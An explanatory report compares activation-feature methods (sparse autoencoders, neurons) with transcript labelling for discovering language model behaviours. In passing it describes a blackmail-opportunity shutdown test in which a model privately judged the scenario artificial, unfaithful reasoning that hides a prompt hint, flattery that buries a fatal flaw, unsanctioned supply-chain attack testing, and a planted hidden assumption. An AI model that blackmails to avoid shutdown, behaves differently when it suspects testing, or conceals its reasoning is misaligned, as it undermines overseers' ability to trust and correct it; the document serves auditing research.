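# Finding out what language models do: features in activations compared with transcripts read by language models

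## Two ways to find out what a language model does

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text and then adjust it with further training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the results often surprise them. Two families of methods try to find a model's behaviours without the investigator having to name them beforehand. One searches the numbers that the model computes internally for recurring patterns. The other has a language model read records of conversations and write short labels for whatever stands out.

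Both methods exist because fixed tests, the usual approach, can miss behaviours. A test designer picks a behaviour, writes prompts that should provoke it and counts how often it occurs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, point out that such tests detect only what their designers built them to measure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for one kind of misconduct in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, name coverage as a main remaining limitation. They had tried a limited number of scenarios, all aimed at one type of behaviour, and thought it very unlikely that they had found every relevant form of undesirable conduct.

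Some behaviours are so particular that no designer would think of testing for them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected responses to tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and had a language model flag anything unexpected. In one flagged response, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, explained a short animation script containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that returns a random whole number. With the values 10 and 2, the function returns anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, giving it as 2 to 9 in the example the researchers describe. After an automated investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 responses. In another conversation, a model converting a user's code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. A fixed test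 is a good way to measure such a habit, but only after somebody has found it.

### Tokens, activations and transcripts

Before a language model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list for every token, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens, so that the numbers for "bank" come to reflect whether the sentence has been about rivers or loans. The model uses the output of the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

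An activation is the list of numbers a language model computes at one layer for one token. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each of its activations holds 8,192 numbers, so a conversation of 500 tokens yields 40,000 activations and some 330 million numbers. Nobody can read these numbers directly, so researchers look for activation features, which are directions in the space of activations that respond to a recognisable property of text, such as French or an apology. A direction is a list of weights **w**, one for each number in the activation **x**, and the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … measures how far the activation points in that direction. Some authors also use "feature" for labels that a language model writes about a conversation. Those are behaviour labels, and they have no direct connection to any activation.

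A transcript is the recorded text of an interaction. It contains the user's turns, the model's responses and, where available, the reasoning the model wrote before responding, which researchers call chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, uses the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, adds up the sides and answers 30 cm. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write at length in this way before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats this practice as an opportunity for automated oversight.

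A model's written reasoning, however revealing, counts as part of the transcript rather than as the computation itself. The model generates it token by token like the rest of its text, and it can omit whatever drove the answer. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers slipped a suggested answer into the prompt. Models usually adopted the suggestion, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers have warned that experiments of this type may exaggerate the problem, but few dispute that written reasoning can be incomplete. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, describes the chain of thought as text that "does not represent the full computation of a model".

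### One conversation, two kinds of output

In an invented example, a user describes a plan to open a café, mentions that rent will take 40% of expected sales, and asks for an opinion. The model writes in its reasoning that the business cannot survive such a rent. Its response opens with "What an exciting plan!", lays out marketing ideas in a table, and ends with a line advising the user to watch fixed costs.

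An investigator who searches activations runs this transcript through a model and passes the resulting activations to a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active units out of a large dictionary. These units are the activation features. A language model has already named them by comparing text that activates each one with text that doesn't, which is called automatic labelling. For the café transcript, the output would be a long token-by-token list of feature names and strengths, with names such as "food and drink businesses", "percentages", "enthusiastic openings", "vertical bars in Markdown tables", and perhaps "financial risk" over parts of the reasoning. A person or another language model would still have to connect the praise to the buried warning, because the list doesn't.

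Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) contains a real case of the same kind. A user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant answers 95 instead of 88. The strongest token-level features concerned digits, arithmetic and numbering systems. To get a feature about incorrect answers to number puzzles, the researchers had to train a different autoencoder on activations averaged over a whole turn. Token-level features are more useful for large sets of transcripts, where software can count how many transcripts contain each feature and compare the counts for two models.

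The other family of methods gives a language model the text of a transcript, whole or one part at a time, and instructs it to list whatever is notable. For the café it might write "praises a plan after finding a fatal flaw", "leaves the main objection out of the response" and "uses a table for marketing ideas". The wording varies between transcripts, so software groups similar labels and a language model names each group. These labels describe behavior in terms a reader understands immediately, but they depend on what the labelling model picks out as notable. It may never label a habit that appears in every transcript but looks ordinary in each, such as writing slightly longer sentences than another model would.

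Both methods produce hypotheses, which are testable statements such as "model A uses more tables than model B". A judge, which is a language model that decides whether a transcript shows a stated behaviour, can then check them against further text. Model diffing is the search for hypotheses about differences between two models, or between two versions of one model.

### Whose activations the method reads

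Whether a method reads text or activations is a separate question from which model computed the activations, though descriptions of these methods often confuse the two. The target model is the model whose behaviour is under investigation, but the activations can come from a different model, called the reader model. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader model, feeding it text from various models and analysing its activations. A single reader with a single sparse autoencoder is enough for text from any source. They used this method to compare Grok-4, a model from xAI, with nine others. The activations they analysed were Llama's as it processed Grok-4's responses, though people could easily assume from the mention of a sparse autoencoder that they were Grok-4's own.

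Methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs are usually called black-box, and methods that also use its activations are called white-box. Analysis with a reader model is white-box for the reader and black-box for the target. Kempf and colleagues, who include a reader-model method in their comparison, accordingly describe both of their approaches as needing only to send prompts to the target and receive its responses.

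| Method | What it analyses | What the investigator needs from the target | Access to anything absent from the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target-model activations | Numbers that the target computes | Its weights, or a developer who will run the analysis | Yes |
| Reader-model activations | Numbers that another model computes from the target's text | Text only | No |
| Transcript labelling | The text | Text only | No |

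The last column follows from what each computation depends on. The target's activations depend on the transcript and on the target's weights, which are the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model turns input into output. A reader model's activations depend on the transcript and on the reader's own weights, so the target's weights affect them only through the words the target produced. Two target models could produce the café transcript word for word, one because its training rewarded flattery and the other because it processed the question as an artificial test. The two targets' activations could differ, but a reader model would receive the same text in both cases and compute the same activations. A labelling model would also receive the same text.

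A more capable reader or labelling model extracts more from the same words. It may recognise a style of evasion that a weaker one would miss, but it is still inferring this from the text.

A target model's activations can add information that its transcripts lack. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a tool that converts a single activation into a passage of ordinary prose. In one safety test, Claude had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. In some transcripts where Claude declined, nothing in the text mentioned a test, but the tool's output included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." Anthropic warns that the tool's descriptions can be wrong and sometimes include details that appear nowhere in the conversation, so its researchers look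 for corroboration before they rely on a finding.

Kempf and colleagues' targets included a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that researchers had trained to assume its user was female. Neither a reader model with a sparse autoencoder nor a language model that compared responses directly uncovered the assumption. When Kempf and colleagues went back to the data, they found that the target had never put the assumption into words on those prompts. They think access to the target's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they did not test this.

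### Cost, label interpretability and coverage

Three measures matter to someone choosing between these methods, and the most straightforward is how much computation and human time each one takes. This includes preparation, such as training a sparse autoencoder and naming its units, and the computation for each new batch of transcripts. The balance between the two depends on how often an investigator returns to the same data. Jiang and colleagues could reuse their autoencoder's output for further comparisons, whereas the language-model methods they tested had to process the responses again each time. If k features are active on each token, a transcript of n tokens produces n × k feature activations for someone to look through, and Anthropic puts the total at thousands to millions even for short transcripts.

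Label interpretability is how easily a person who sees only the label can tell what it claims and which transcripts it would fit, whether or not the claim is true. It depends largely on abstraction level, meaning how far a label describes overall conduct as opposed to particular words or symbols. When Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method reported that one version "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw a table in Markdown. Both describe the same habit, but most readers would need a moment to recognize it in the second description. Labels can also be too abstract. "Model A produces better responses" is easy to read but gives an investigator almost nothing to check.

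Coverage is the share of a model's real behaviours, or of the real differences between two models, that a method finds:

coverage = real behaviours found ÷ all real behaviours

Anthropic uses the same word for a different quantity, how completely a set of features describes a single turn. Researchers can estimate the numerator of the fraction by checking each hypothesis. The denominator is hard to estimate because nobody has a complete list of what a model does. The evaluation framework of Kempf and colleagues scores only the hypotheses a method produces, and they acknowledge that it cannot assess whether true differences go undetected. A method could therefore have perfect accuracy if it reported three real differences and missed three hundred others.

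Behaviours are hard to count, even in principle. More tables, more pipe characters and more structured formatting could be one behaviour or three, depending on how abstractly they are described. The count also grows with the range of prompts, because some behaviours appear only in certain settings, for example in answers to medical questions or after two hours of autonomous coding.

Ecologists partly solve a similar problem by estimating how many species they have missed from the ones they have seen. In the Good–Turing method, the chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen species is roughly n₁/N, where N is the number of observations so far and n₁ is the number of species seen exactly once. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses techniques of this kind to estimate how many theorems language models have learned. They suit behaviours less well, because the estimate assumes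 that an observer recognises a new species on meeting it, and a behaviour that a detection method misses is never counted, even as a single sighting.

Instead, researchers mostly plant a behaviour in a model through extra training and see whether a method recovers it, so that at least one entry on the list is certain. Karvonen and colleagues caution that results from such experiments can vary considerably with how the model was trained, and that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. The extra training also usually changes the model in other ways. The Gemma model with the hidden assumption about its users gave shorter and less detailed responses than the original, and sometimes repeated itself or broke off. Both methods detected this decline in quality, which was real but unintended.

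## How features are found in a model's activations

In 2022 and 2023, researchers examined neurons, the individual units inside a model's layers, one at a time and found that many respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more properties of text than it has neurons, so each property becomes a direction that runs across many neurons. On this view, the directions are the useful units, so researchers need to find them.

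### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions without any labelled examples. Its encoder turns an activation **x** into a longer list **a**, with one number for each unit in the dictionary:

**a** = ReLU(E **x** + **b**)

E is a table of weights with one row per unit, so every unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. The list **b** adds an offset to each sum, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. A unit "fires" when its value is above zero, which happens only if the activation points far enough in that unit's direction. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the units that fired:

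**x̂** = D **a** + **c**

Each column of D is one unit's direction, and **c** is another offset. Training adjusts all these numbers, over hundreds of millions of tokens, to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the firing units, and λ sets its weight.

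Suppose an activation has only two numbers, **x** = (3, 4), and the dictionary has three units with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let λ be 0.1 and **c** be zero. Units 1 and 2 could rebuild the activation perfectly with strengths 3 and 4. The error would be 0 and the penalty 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, for a loss of 0.7. Unit 3 alone can rebuild it almost exactly. With offsets of −4, −4 and −0.05, the encoder computes 3 − 4 = −1, 4 − 4 = 0 and 5 − 0.05 = 4.95 for the three units, and ReLU leaves only unit 3 firing. The decoder returns 4.95 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.97, 3.96). The squared error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.495, for a loss of 0.4975, so training favours the single unit. If λ were zero, both solutions could reach a loss of zero, and training would favour neither.

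The penalty also pulls every value down a little, which is why the best strength for unit 3 in the example is 4.95 instead of 5. TopK autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty. Instead, they keep the K largest values and set the rest to zero. With K = 1 and no offsets, the autoencoder in the example would keep the 5 and rebuild (3, 4) exactly. A common variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so one token can use more units than another.

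### Choosing a layer, a dictionary size and a number of active units

Most researchers take activations from the middle of the model or somewhat later, because early layers tend to be closely tied to individual tokens and the last layers to the choice of the next token. Jiang and colleagues' autoencoder uses activations from layer 50 of Llama's 80. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used layer 31 of Google's Gemma 3 27B, roughly its midpoint. They also tried layers 16 and 40 and two smaller Gemma models, and the share of hypotheses that passed their tests barely changed, so the exact layer seems to matter little within a broad middle range.

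How well an autoencoder works on a given text can depend on the text it was trained on. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) reports that some autoencoders trained only on a model's responses rebuilt users' turns 1.5 to 3 times worse than the responses. Publishers also edit what they release. The autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used has 65,536 units but only 61,521 labels. They suggest that the gap may exist because its developer, the interpretability company Goodfire, removed many features related to harmful content. Such removals would matter to an investigator looking for harmful behaviour.

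A dictionary always has more units than there are numbers in the activation it describes. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) gives typical sizes for public autoencoders: about 32,000 units for the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 activation, 16,000 for the 2,304 in a small Gemma model, and 32,000 for the 4,096 in a Llama model. Yan and colleagues used 262,000 units. If a dictionary is too small, properties that often occur together have to share a unit. A larger dictionary splits general features into specific ones, some of which reflect peculiarities of the training text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared dictionaries of 16,000 and 131,000 units for Gemma 2 9B and found signs that the larger one had learned more features specific to its training data.

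A general feature can also fail to fire on cases it should cover because a more specific feature fires instead, a problem called feature absorption. For example, if a dictionary has one unit for dogs and another for poodles, the sparsity penalty favors firing only the poodle unit on "poodle". A reader would not expect this gap from the dog unit's label, and using that unit to count texts that mention dogs gives too low a number.

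Researchers call the number of units that fire per token L0. Raising it improves reconstruction but leaves more to read. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that L0 has a correct value. They built artificial activations from 50 known directions, with 11 present on average, and trained autoencoders to use 5, 11 or 18 units at a time. The autoencoder that used 11 units recovered the true directions. The one that used 18 still found many of them but mixed others together, and in the one that used 5, every unit was a mixture.

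The loss causes the mixing. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an autoencoder the correct directions but allowed it only 5 active units, its mean squared error was 4.88, while the trained autoencoder with the wrong directions reached 2.73. If two properties tend to appear together, a unit that contains some of each can partly account for both while using only one of the five active units. If two properties rarely appear together, a unit for one may instead contain some of the other with the opposite sign. Harry Potter seldom comes up in French poetry, for example, so a unit for French poetry may acquire a component that points away from Harry Potter. Better reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

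Nobody has a list of the true directions in a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect check. They measure the overlap between decoder directions as the average absolute cosine similarity of every pair, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones. Units that mix several true directions have some of them in common, so mixing raises the average. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose steeply once the number of active units fell below about 200. Autoencoders near that point also did best on tests that used a few of their units to identify known properties of text. For one Gemma layer, the overlap stays flat over a wide range, so the check is better at ruling out bad numbers of active units than at finding the best one.

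Many public autoencoders use fewer than 100 active units, even for large models. The standard releases for Gemma 2 have a target of about 100, and Der and colleagues used 128 on a model with 7 billion parameters. The right number could differ for each of these models and layers, but some units in a public autoencoder will probably respond to more than one thing. Extra training may not fix this. In the artificial setting, an autoencoder that started with too few active units never fully recovered after the researchers raised the number to the correct one.

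### Naming the features

Training produces numbered units without names. To name one, software runs a large body of text through the model, records where the unit fires and gives examples to a language model. Jiang and colleagues give it ten random phrases on which the unit fires and ten on which it doesn't, and ask for a label that captures what the firing phrases have in common. If those phrases mention a spaniel, a kennel and a dog show, the label might be "mentions of dogs". The non-firing phrases rule out very broad labels, such as "English prose". They seldom rule out a label that is only slightly too broad, such as "pets", because ten random phrases are unlikely to mention a cat.

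Other researchers show the language model only a feature's strongest examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes giving GPT-4.1 the 40 passages on which a feature fired hardest, each with 32 tokens of context around the firing token. Strong examples make the pattern easy to see, but they can lead to a label that is narrower than the feature. A feature that fires hardest on furious complaints may also fire weakly on any mention of customer service, and most of its firings could be weak ones.

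Yan and colleagues prompt the language model for more than a name, asking it to describe separately the token pattern, the contexts in which it appears and what it might reveal about behaviour. One of their features fires on the word "fundamental", both in messages about the foundations of an alliance and in reports of system errors. A label based on the word alone would not show that the error reports may point to a software bug.

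A language model that sees one batch of examples and writes one label cannot correct a bad guess. *SAGE* (2025) uses an agent that proposes several explanations for a feature, tests them on the autoencoder and revises them, which helps with features that respond to more than one pattern. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains language models to write feature labels, using the features' measured activations as feedback.

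Labels also depend on the text the examples come from. A feature that responds to polite refusals in chat transcripts may respond to something else in computer code. Jiang and colleagues therefore relabel the features that matter most in a given comparison, after the counting and before drawing conclusions.

### From token values to a statement about behaviour

A response of 500 tokens, passed through Llama and an autoencoder with 65,536 units, gives a table of almost 33 million values, nearly all of them zero. To compare two models' responses to the same prompts, Jiang and colleagues reduce these tables in four steps:

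1. For each feature, take its highest value on any token of the response.
2. Replace that value with 1 if the feature fired at all and with 0 if it did not.
3. For each model, compute the share of responses in which the feature has a 1.
4. Subtract one model's share from the other's and rank the features by the difference.

If a feature for table symbols fires in 140 of 1,000 responses from model A and in 10 of 1,000 from model B, the difference is 13 percentage points and the feature will probably rank high. With more than two models, the highest share among the other models is subtracted from the target model's share, so a top-ranked feature fires in a larger share of the target's responses than of any other model's. A language model then writes new labels for the top 200 features. Another prompt contains these labels and the question "What are the most significant, interesting differences?"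 The answer contains at most ten hypotheses, which a judge checks against the responses.

The ones and zeros can also show which features occur together. Jiang and colleagues use normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two features i and j share a document with how often they would by chance:

NPMI = log[p(i, j) ÷ (p(i) × p(j))] ÷ −log p(i, j)

If two features each appear in 5% of documents, they would appear together in 0.25% of documents by chance. If they actually appear together in 4%, their score is 0.86. The score is 0 for independent features and 1 for features that always occur together. Most high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers keep only pairs whose labels have dissimilar meanings. They can also pair features of prompts with features of responses to look for unusual behaviors that certain kinds of request trigger.

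Recording only whether each feature fired in a response keeps a single emphatic passage from dominating the count, but it makes the count sensitive to response length. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of a Qwen model whose responses averaged 68 and 496 tokens. A feature that fired by accident on one token in a thousand would appear in about 7% of 68-token responses and 39% of 496-token responses. That 32-point gap would rank the feature high on the list, even though it fired at the same rate per token in both models. A large difference in response length is worth ruling out before interpreting the top-ranked features.

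Jiang and colleagues gave the reader model only the responses. Kempf and colleagues give it the prompt followed by the response, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was "Should I help my friend?" or "Should I hurt my friend?" The activations on the response's tokens then reflect the prompt too, since each layer draws on earlier tokens. They take each feature's maximum over the response's tokens only, because a table in the user's prompt would otherwise set the table feature to 1 for both models and hide any difference between their responses in that feature.

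Yan and colleagues trained a large Qwen model to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and betrayal, and wanted to know how its behaviour changed during training. A full game was about 50,000 tokens long. They cut each transcript into overlapping spans of 1,024 tokens, ran these through Gemma 3 27B as the reader model, and kept up to 100 of the strongest features per token, about 6 billion values in total. They used only the player's own text and left out the system prompt and the game software's replies.

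The researchers looked for features that rose or fell across training steps, rather than comparing two groups. They summarised each feature in each game in four ways, by whether it fired at all and by its maximum, mean and sum. They then correlated each summary with the training step, using two measures that can detect a steady trend even if it isn't a straight line. The sum, combined with Spearman's rank correlation, led to the highest share of hypotheses that passed later tests. The other combinations found different features, so the researchers kept all eight.

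The result was a long list of separate findings, such as a rise in possessive pronouns like "our" and "my", that are hard to interpret individually. Yan and colleagues introduce Meta-Autointerp, which adds two steps after the labelling. A language model first rates each feature from 1 to 5 for its usefulness in understanding the player's behaviour, and features rated below 3 are dropped. A language model then sorts the rest into themes, keeping rising and falling features apart, and writes one hypothesis per theme, quoting specific words. An example in their prompt combines the possessives with phrases such as "work together" and "I propose" into one hypothesis about alliance-building language.

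These groups, which the researchers call Meta-Features, passed the researchers' tests far more often than single features did. Most of the improvement seems to come from grouping, since the groups performed about as well without the filter. The filter's instructions define "interesting" in terms of strategy among several players, so the search still depends partly on guessing in advance what to look for, which a search through activations should avoid. In both pipelines, a language model finally turns a list of labels into a claim about behaviour, and that claim can go beyond anything the features measure.

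### Why so many features concern syntax

A dictionary of features contains many about punctuation and grammar. The labels that Jiang and colleagues print include one for German punctuation marks at the end of a phrase and one for the word "the" before a general noun. Anthropic calls such features "boring" because they have little bearing on safety.

Features for local details of the text are common because, as Der and colleagues point out, much of a token's activation must encode where the token stands in the text and what is likely to come next. An autoencoder that rebuilds each token separately has to reproduce this information, and its loss does not reward it for separating the tone of a whole response from the details of a single word. For example, a hostile tone may add a little to each of 400 activations, while a closing bracket adds a lot to one.

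Turn-averaged autoencoders change the input and leave the rest of the method alone. For a turn of n tokens, Der and colleagues compute the average activation

**x̄** = (**x**₁ + **x**₂ + … + **x**ₙ) ÷ n

and train an ordinary autoencoder to rebuild **x̄**. A component of size 1 on every token of a 400-token turn still has size 1 in the average. A component of size 5 on only two tokens shrinks to 0.025. The output shrinks as well. With 128 active units, a token-level autoencoder reports 51,200 values for that turn and the turn-averaged one reports 128. Feeding averages into an existing token-level autoencoder is no substitute: its reconstruction error on them was more than three times that of one trained for the purpose.

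Der and colleagues trained both kinds on Qwen 2.5 7B and compared them in two ways. In a matching test, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the feature labels for one turn and had to pick that turn out of ten. It succeeded 95% of the time with token-level features, each represented by its maximum over the turn, and 74% of the time with turn-averaged features, compared with 10% for guessing. Token-level features do well here because a few rare words are enough to identify a text.

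In the other test, the judge chose which list of labels described a turn more fully. It preferred the turn-averaged list 77% of the time according to Anthropic's summary of June 2026, and 79.7% in the full paper. Several parts of the design favoured this result. The judge compared both lists with a 24-part summary covering things such as tone, persona and intent. The summary had to be written without quoting or paraphrasing the turn, which left little for word-level features to match. The language model that named the features was also shown whole turns for one kind and marked tokens for the other, so some of the advantage may come from the labels rather than the features.

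The preference also depended on how the researchers ran the judge. When they wrote the start of Sonnet's answer, a common way to control the format, Sonnet chose between the lists at random. When Sonnet wrote the whole answer itself, it favoured the turn-averaged list, as did a smaller Claude model under both conditions, by margins from 68% to 84%. The turn-averaged list also scored slightly higher, 0.663 against 0.617, on a measure of how similar the feature labels were to the parts of the summary, which used no judge.

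These results suggest that turn averages are useful for finding traits that affect a whole response, such as flattery or a persona. They are less suited to brief behaviours, because one false sentence in a long, otherwise honest answer barely changes the average. Der and colleagues also built a nested autoencoder in which half the units learn to rebuild the average and the full set learns to rebuild single tokens. It rebuilt tokens almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder, but judges usually found its feature lists less complete than those of either specialised autoencoder.

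### Studying neurons directly

The account so far assumes that a model's own neurons are too tangled to read. Researchers at Goodfire, which made the autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used, now dispute this. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, argues that the field misread its founding evidence for superposition. The best-known example came from InceptionV1, an image model in which a car detector seemed to spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit in 2019, now says that no later part of the network reads the car signal back out of that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published case.

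Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer could be interpreted. Cammarata reports that later improvements in network design, without a larger model or different training data, make 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata also compared networks across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller ones had coarser neurons, with one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. Under superposition, smaller networks would be expected to pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

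For language models the evidence is more preliminary. Strongly positive and strongly negative values of a neuron can mean different things, so Cammarata treats each end of its range as a separate "pole". In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the increase to better tools and newer models. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated jobs acquired them through a series of related steps. One responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

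These percentages depend on how much weight weak activations get. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to voyages and steam engines, and a strict critic could count those as extra functions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the weak activations matter to the model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at every step in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. This supports interpreting neurons by their strong activations. However, the loss is averaged over all kinds of text, so a behaviour that appears in one transcript in a thousand could depend on weak activations without affecting the average much.

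Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write descriptions of them. A judge given a description could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy contrast, but a language model could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

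If this holds up, investigators could skip the autoencoder. They would not have to choose a dictionary size or a number of active units, and they would avoid the mixing that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe, which comes from training the dictionary. They could study a new open model on the day of its release. They would also be looking at parts of the model's actual computation, whereas an autoencoder always leaves something out. For example, the token-level autoencoder of Der and colleagues failed to reproduce about 16% of the activations, measured by squared size.

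Using neurons instead of autoencoder units would hardly change the later steps. Neurons fire on single tokens, like the units of an ordinary autoencoder, so someone would still have to name them, combine their values over a response and compare the counts. Neuron 500 in one model generally does not correspond to neuron 500 in another, so comparing two unrelated models would still require one reader model to process the text of both.

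## How language models label behaviours by reading transcripts

Investigators who use autoencoder units or neurons have to work out how numbers relate to a model's behaviour, while transcript labelling works directly from the text. Labelling methods differ mainly in how much text the labelling model is given at once, which largely determines the behaviours it can detect.

### Labelling one piece of a conversation at a time

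The simplest design is called LLM-driven feature discovery, although it produces behaviour labels and has nothing to do with activation features. It has five steps:

1. Split each transcript into the user's turns, the model's thoughts (its written reasoning) and the model's responses.
2. Give each piece separately to a language model and ask for 10 to 20 notable things about it.
3. Convert every label into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists.
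4. Cluster the embeddings, keeping user, thought and response labels apart.
5. Show a language model 100 random labels from each cluster and ask for a name of about five words.

The method's developers ran it on 100,000 chat transcripts from Google's Gemini. With 10 to 20 labels for each of three pieces per transcript, that would give 3 to 6 million labels, which they reduced to 20,000 clusters. That is still too many to read, so they had a language model rate the clusters from 1 to 100 for how much they would interest a safety researcher. It rated ten at a time, which made the scores more consistent.

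The developers found the clusters of thoughts especially interesting. One cluster contained thoughts about how many tokens Gemini could generate, another contained thoughts about whether a scenario was real or a roleplay, and a third contained thoughts stuck in infinite loops. The developers thought even the clusters with middling and low ratings described coherent behaviour. They withheld clusters that would have leaked user information or described idiosyncratic parts of Gemini's thoughts, so the published examples are a selection.

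The labelling model is given only one piece at a time, so it can't copy a response label from the user's request, but it also can't label anything that depends on two pieces. For the café owner in the earlier example, it might label the thoughts "identifies a fatal flaw" and the response "enthusiastic praise". It could not produce the label "praises a plan after finding a fatal flaw". An investigator could recover the connection by counting how often the two labels occur in the same transcript, but would have to either think of that pair first or test a very large number of pairs.

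The instructions to the labelling model include 23 sample labels, such as "Talks about apples", "Uses emojis" and "The model is depressed", with a request not to anchor on any of them. Samples convey the right level of detail, but they also suggest what to look for. The cluster about whether a scenario is real or a roleplay is close to three of the samples, "Very realistic", "Very fictional" and "Roleplaying". Gemini may well think about this often, and the labelling model clearly went beyond the samples, since it also produced labels about token limits and infinite loops. Labelling the same transcripts again with different samples would show how much the first set influenced the result.

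Clustering the labels adds more errors. Embeddings reflect subject matter as well as behaviour, so "uses a table for marketing ideas" could be grouped with other labels about tables or about marketing. The model that names each cluster is given only the labels, not the transcripts, and has to summarise them in about five words. Some of the names, such as "Comparative Analysis and Evaluation", are too vague to test.

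The developers sometimes thought of their method as a black-box sparse autoencoder, since it also turns text into a list of named properties. They say that an autoencoder gives thousands of features per context, while their method gives 20 to 30 labels, which they consider higher-level. They also find it easier to see why a label applies, because a language model reasoned that it did, whereas a feature applies because its direction helped to rebuild an activation. But they expect labelling to require more computation, and researchers cannot use a label to steer a model, that is, to change its behaviour by adding a direction to its activations.

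### Predicting responses from user labels

The developers also tested whether the labels on a user's turns could predict the labels on Gemini's thoughts and responses. For the 1,000 most common thought and response clusters, they trained logistic regressions, simple classifiers that add up a weight for each user label present and convert the total into a probability. They scored the predictions on separate test data with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

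F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged responses that are flagged correctly, and recall is the share of actual cases that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one. When a label is rare, even a low rate of false alarms reduces F1 sharply. For example, if a label applies to 1,000 of 100,000 responses, a classifier that flags 800 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, or 1,980 responses, has a recall of 0.80 but a precision of only 0.29. Its F1 is 0.42, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.54.

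Most predictions failed. These were the best:

| Piece | Label to predict | F1 | Strongest predictor among the user labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | HTTP status codes and errors | 0.89 | External resource and source dependencies |
| Response | Portuguese language | 0.85 | Portuguese phrases and quotes |
| Response | Three-dimensional coordinates | 0.84 | Requests for voxel art |
| Response | Boxed final answers | 0.80 | Mathematical word problems |
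| Response | Korean language and script | 0.78 | Korean language usage |
| Thought | Age estimation | 0.78 | Gender identification |
| Thought | Exploration mode awareness | 0.70 | Robotics topics |
| Thought | Detailed pose analysis | 0.60 | Character development tasks |
| Thought | Game state analysis | 0.59 | Strategy guides and tactical advice |
| Thought | Comparative analysis | 0.53 | Questions about images |

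Most of the successful predictions are obvious, such as that people who write in Portuguese tend to get answers in Portuguese. The failures are harder to interpret, because Gemini's behaviour may depend on details of a request that 10 to 20 short labels leave out, or the labels may be inconsistent. If bullet points are labelled in only some of the responses that contain them, even perfect predictions of bullet points would score badly. The developers described the project as short and preliminary and did not plan to continue it.

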